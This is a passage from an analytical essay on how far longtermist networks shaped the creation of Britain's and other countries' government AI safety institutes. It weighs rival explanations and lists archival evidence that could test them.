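Longtermist organisations are concentrated in Britain and the United States, especially in Oxford, London and San Francisco. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and India have nothing like that presence, yet all have similar government AI safety institutes. If their governments built these independently, a strong local longtermist network can't have been necessary.

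All of these institutes came after Britain's, however, and some governments learned from it directly. Jade Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. Olivia Shen, an Australian policy researcher who helped to organise the visit, told The New York Times, in the article that The Star republished, that the British institute had become a template. Statisticians call this Galton's problem. When societies copy each other, their similarities may not be independent evidence. The spread of institutes shows that a government can adopt the idea without many longtermists, but not whether Britain would have had the idea without them.

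The United States created its institute partly out of rivalry with Britain, as well as in imitation of it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at Bletchley, six days after Sunak had promised that Britain would set up the world's first. BNN Bloomberg (2023) quoted her telling the summit that "we will compete as nations". It also quoted Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, calling the timing insensitive. The United States has a large longtermist network of its own, so it would be a poor test of whether governments would have acted without longtermist influence, even if its officials had not known about the British plan.

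Later governments also don't want to depend on what companies claim about their own models or on secret American assessments, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. That alone could lead a government to want its own testers, whatever its view of the far future.

The G7's work in 2023 is a better test because it began before the British summit, under Japan's chairmanship. Its first list of subjects, in May, contained nothing about losing control of AI. By the end of October, the G7 was asking developers, in a voluntary code, to consider whether models could copy themselves or train other models. In between, American companies made safety promises to the White House and British officials prepared for the Bletchley summit. The change suggests that ChatGPT by itself put AI on the agenda, while concern about loss of control spread from a smaller group of people. That group included company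 researchers and longtermists, and many people were both.

### Advocates with people and plans ready

These comparisons suggest that longtermists had people and proposals ready when the government wanted action on AI, but did not create that demand. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in 1984, in which advocates keep promoting a favourite solution until a crisis and a willing politician give them an opening. The order on DNA screening looks like an example. In Britain, the government had money and an anxious prime minister but hardly any staff who understood frontier models. Researchers who had spent years on AI safety could start within weeks and already knew which tests they wanted to run.

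Some critics think the movement did far more. Spiked (2023) claimed that followers of "cranky, esoteric fringe ideologies" had "captured Westminster" with billionaires' money. In the United States, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the national debate. According to Fortune (2025), his evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. That gap does not support his conclusion, because the two countries differ in their media, politics and economic experience as well as in what Open Philanthropy funds. Better evidence would be a change in American opinion that followed the grants and did not occur in similar countries.

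These critics can make a more persuasive case without alleging propaganda. Without a decade of longtermist funding, there might have been no extinction statement and few independent groups able to test a model for signs of deception. Ministers looking for help after ChatGPT's release would have turned to the Alan Turing Institute or the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and might well have ended up with an institute to study bias, privacy and reliability. On this argument, the readiness of the longtermist-funded groups was decisive because it determined which dangers the government studied.

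Sceptics can answer that somebody else would have supplied much the same thing. OpenAI and DeepMind had their own safety researchers, and British intelligence could have organised tests for hacking and weapons. Sceptics can also point out that the history by Ritchie and colleagues attributes the events of 2023 to ChatGPT, the open letters, the company heads and Sunak, not to *The Precipice* or *Future Proof*. Markus Anderljung worked on both *Future Proof* and the history, so he could have claimed credit there. But people accused of excessive influence have a reason not to claim it, and two of those four causes involve people with links to longtermism.

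The intermediate view fits the public evidence better than either extreme, partly because it claims less. It is also at risk of being impossible to disprove, since advocates for almost any policy can say that they were ready. Several kinds of evidence would put it to a real test:

- Official papers from 24 April to 12 June 2023 could show who proposed turning the taskforce towards safety. If officials wanted safety research first and then asked longtermists how to do it, the view is right. If longtermists persuaded a reluctant Downing Street, it gives them too little credit.
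- Early drafts of the taskforce's tests could show where the work on loss of control came from. A draft from GCHQ or a company, written without help from longtermist-funded researchers, would count heavily against the view.
- Records of recruitment could show whether equally qualified people from other backgrounds were available. If they were, longtermists were convenient but replaceable.
- Proof that another government planned similar tests before it had contact with Britain, the American companies or the researchers around them would suggest that the idea didn't depend on longtermists.

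British government papers normally go to the National Archives after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s for the first three. Freedom of information requests could produce some of them earlier, but departments may withhold advice on forming policy. Clifford, Hogarth and Henry de Zoete, who led the work on the summit and the institute from Downing Street according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, could say much sooner whose proposals they had seen. Dated messages would be more reliable than their memories, because the witnesses to the May meeting could easily have confused the order of events.
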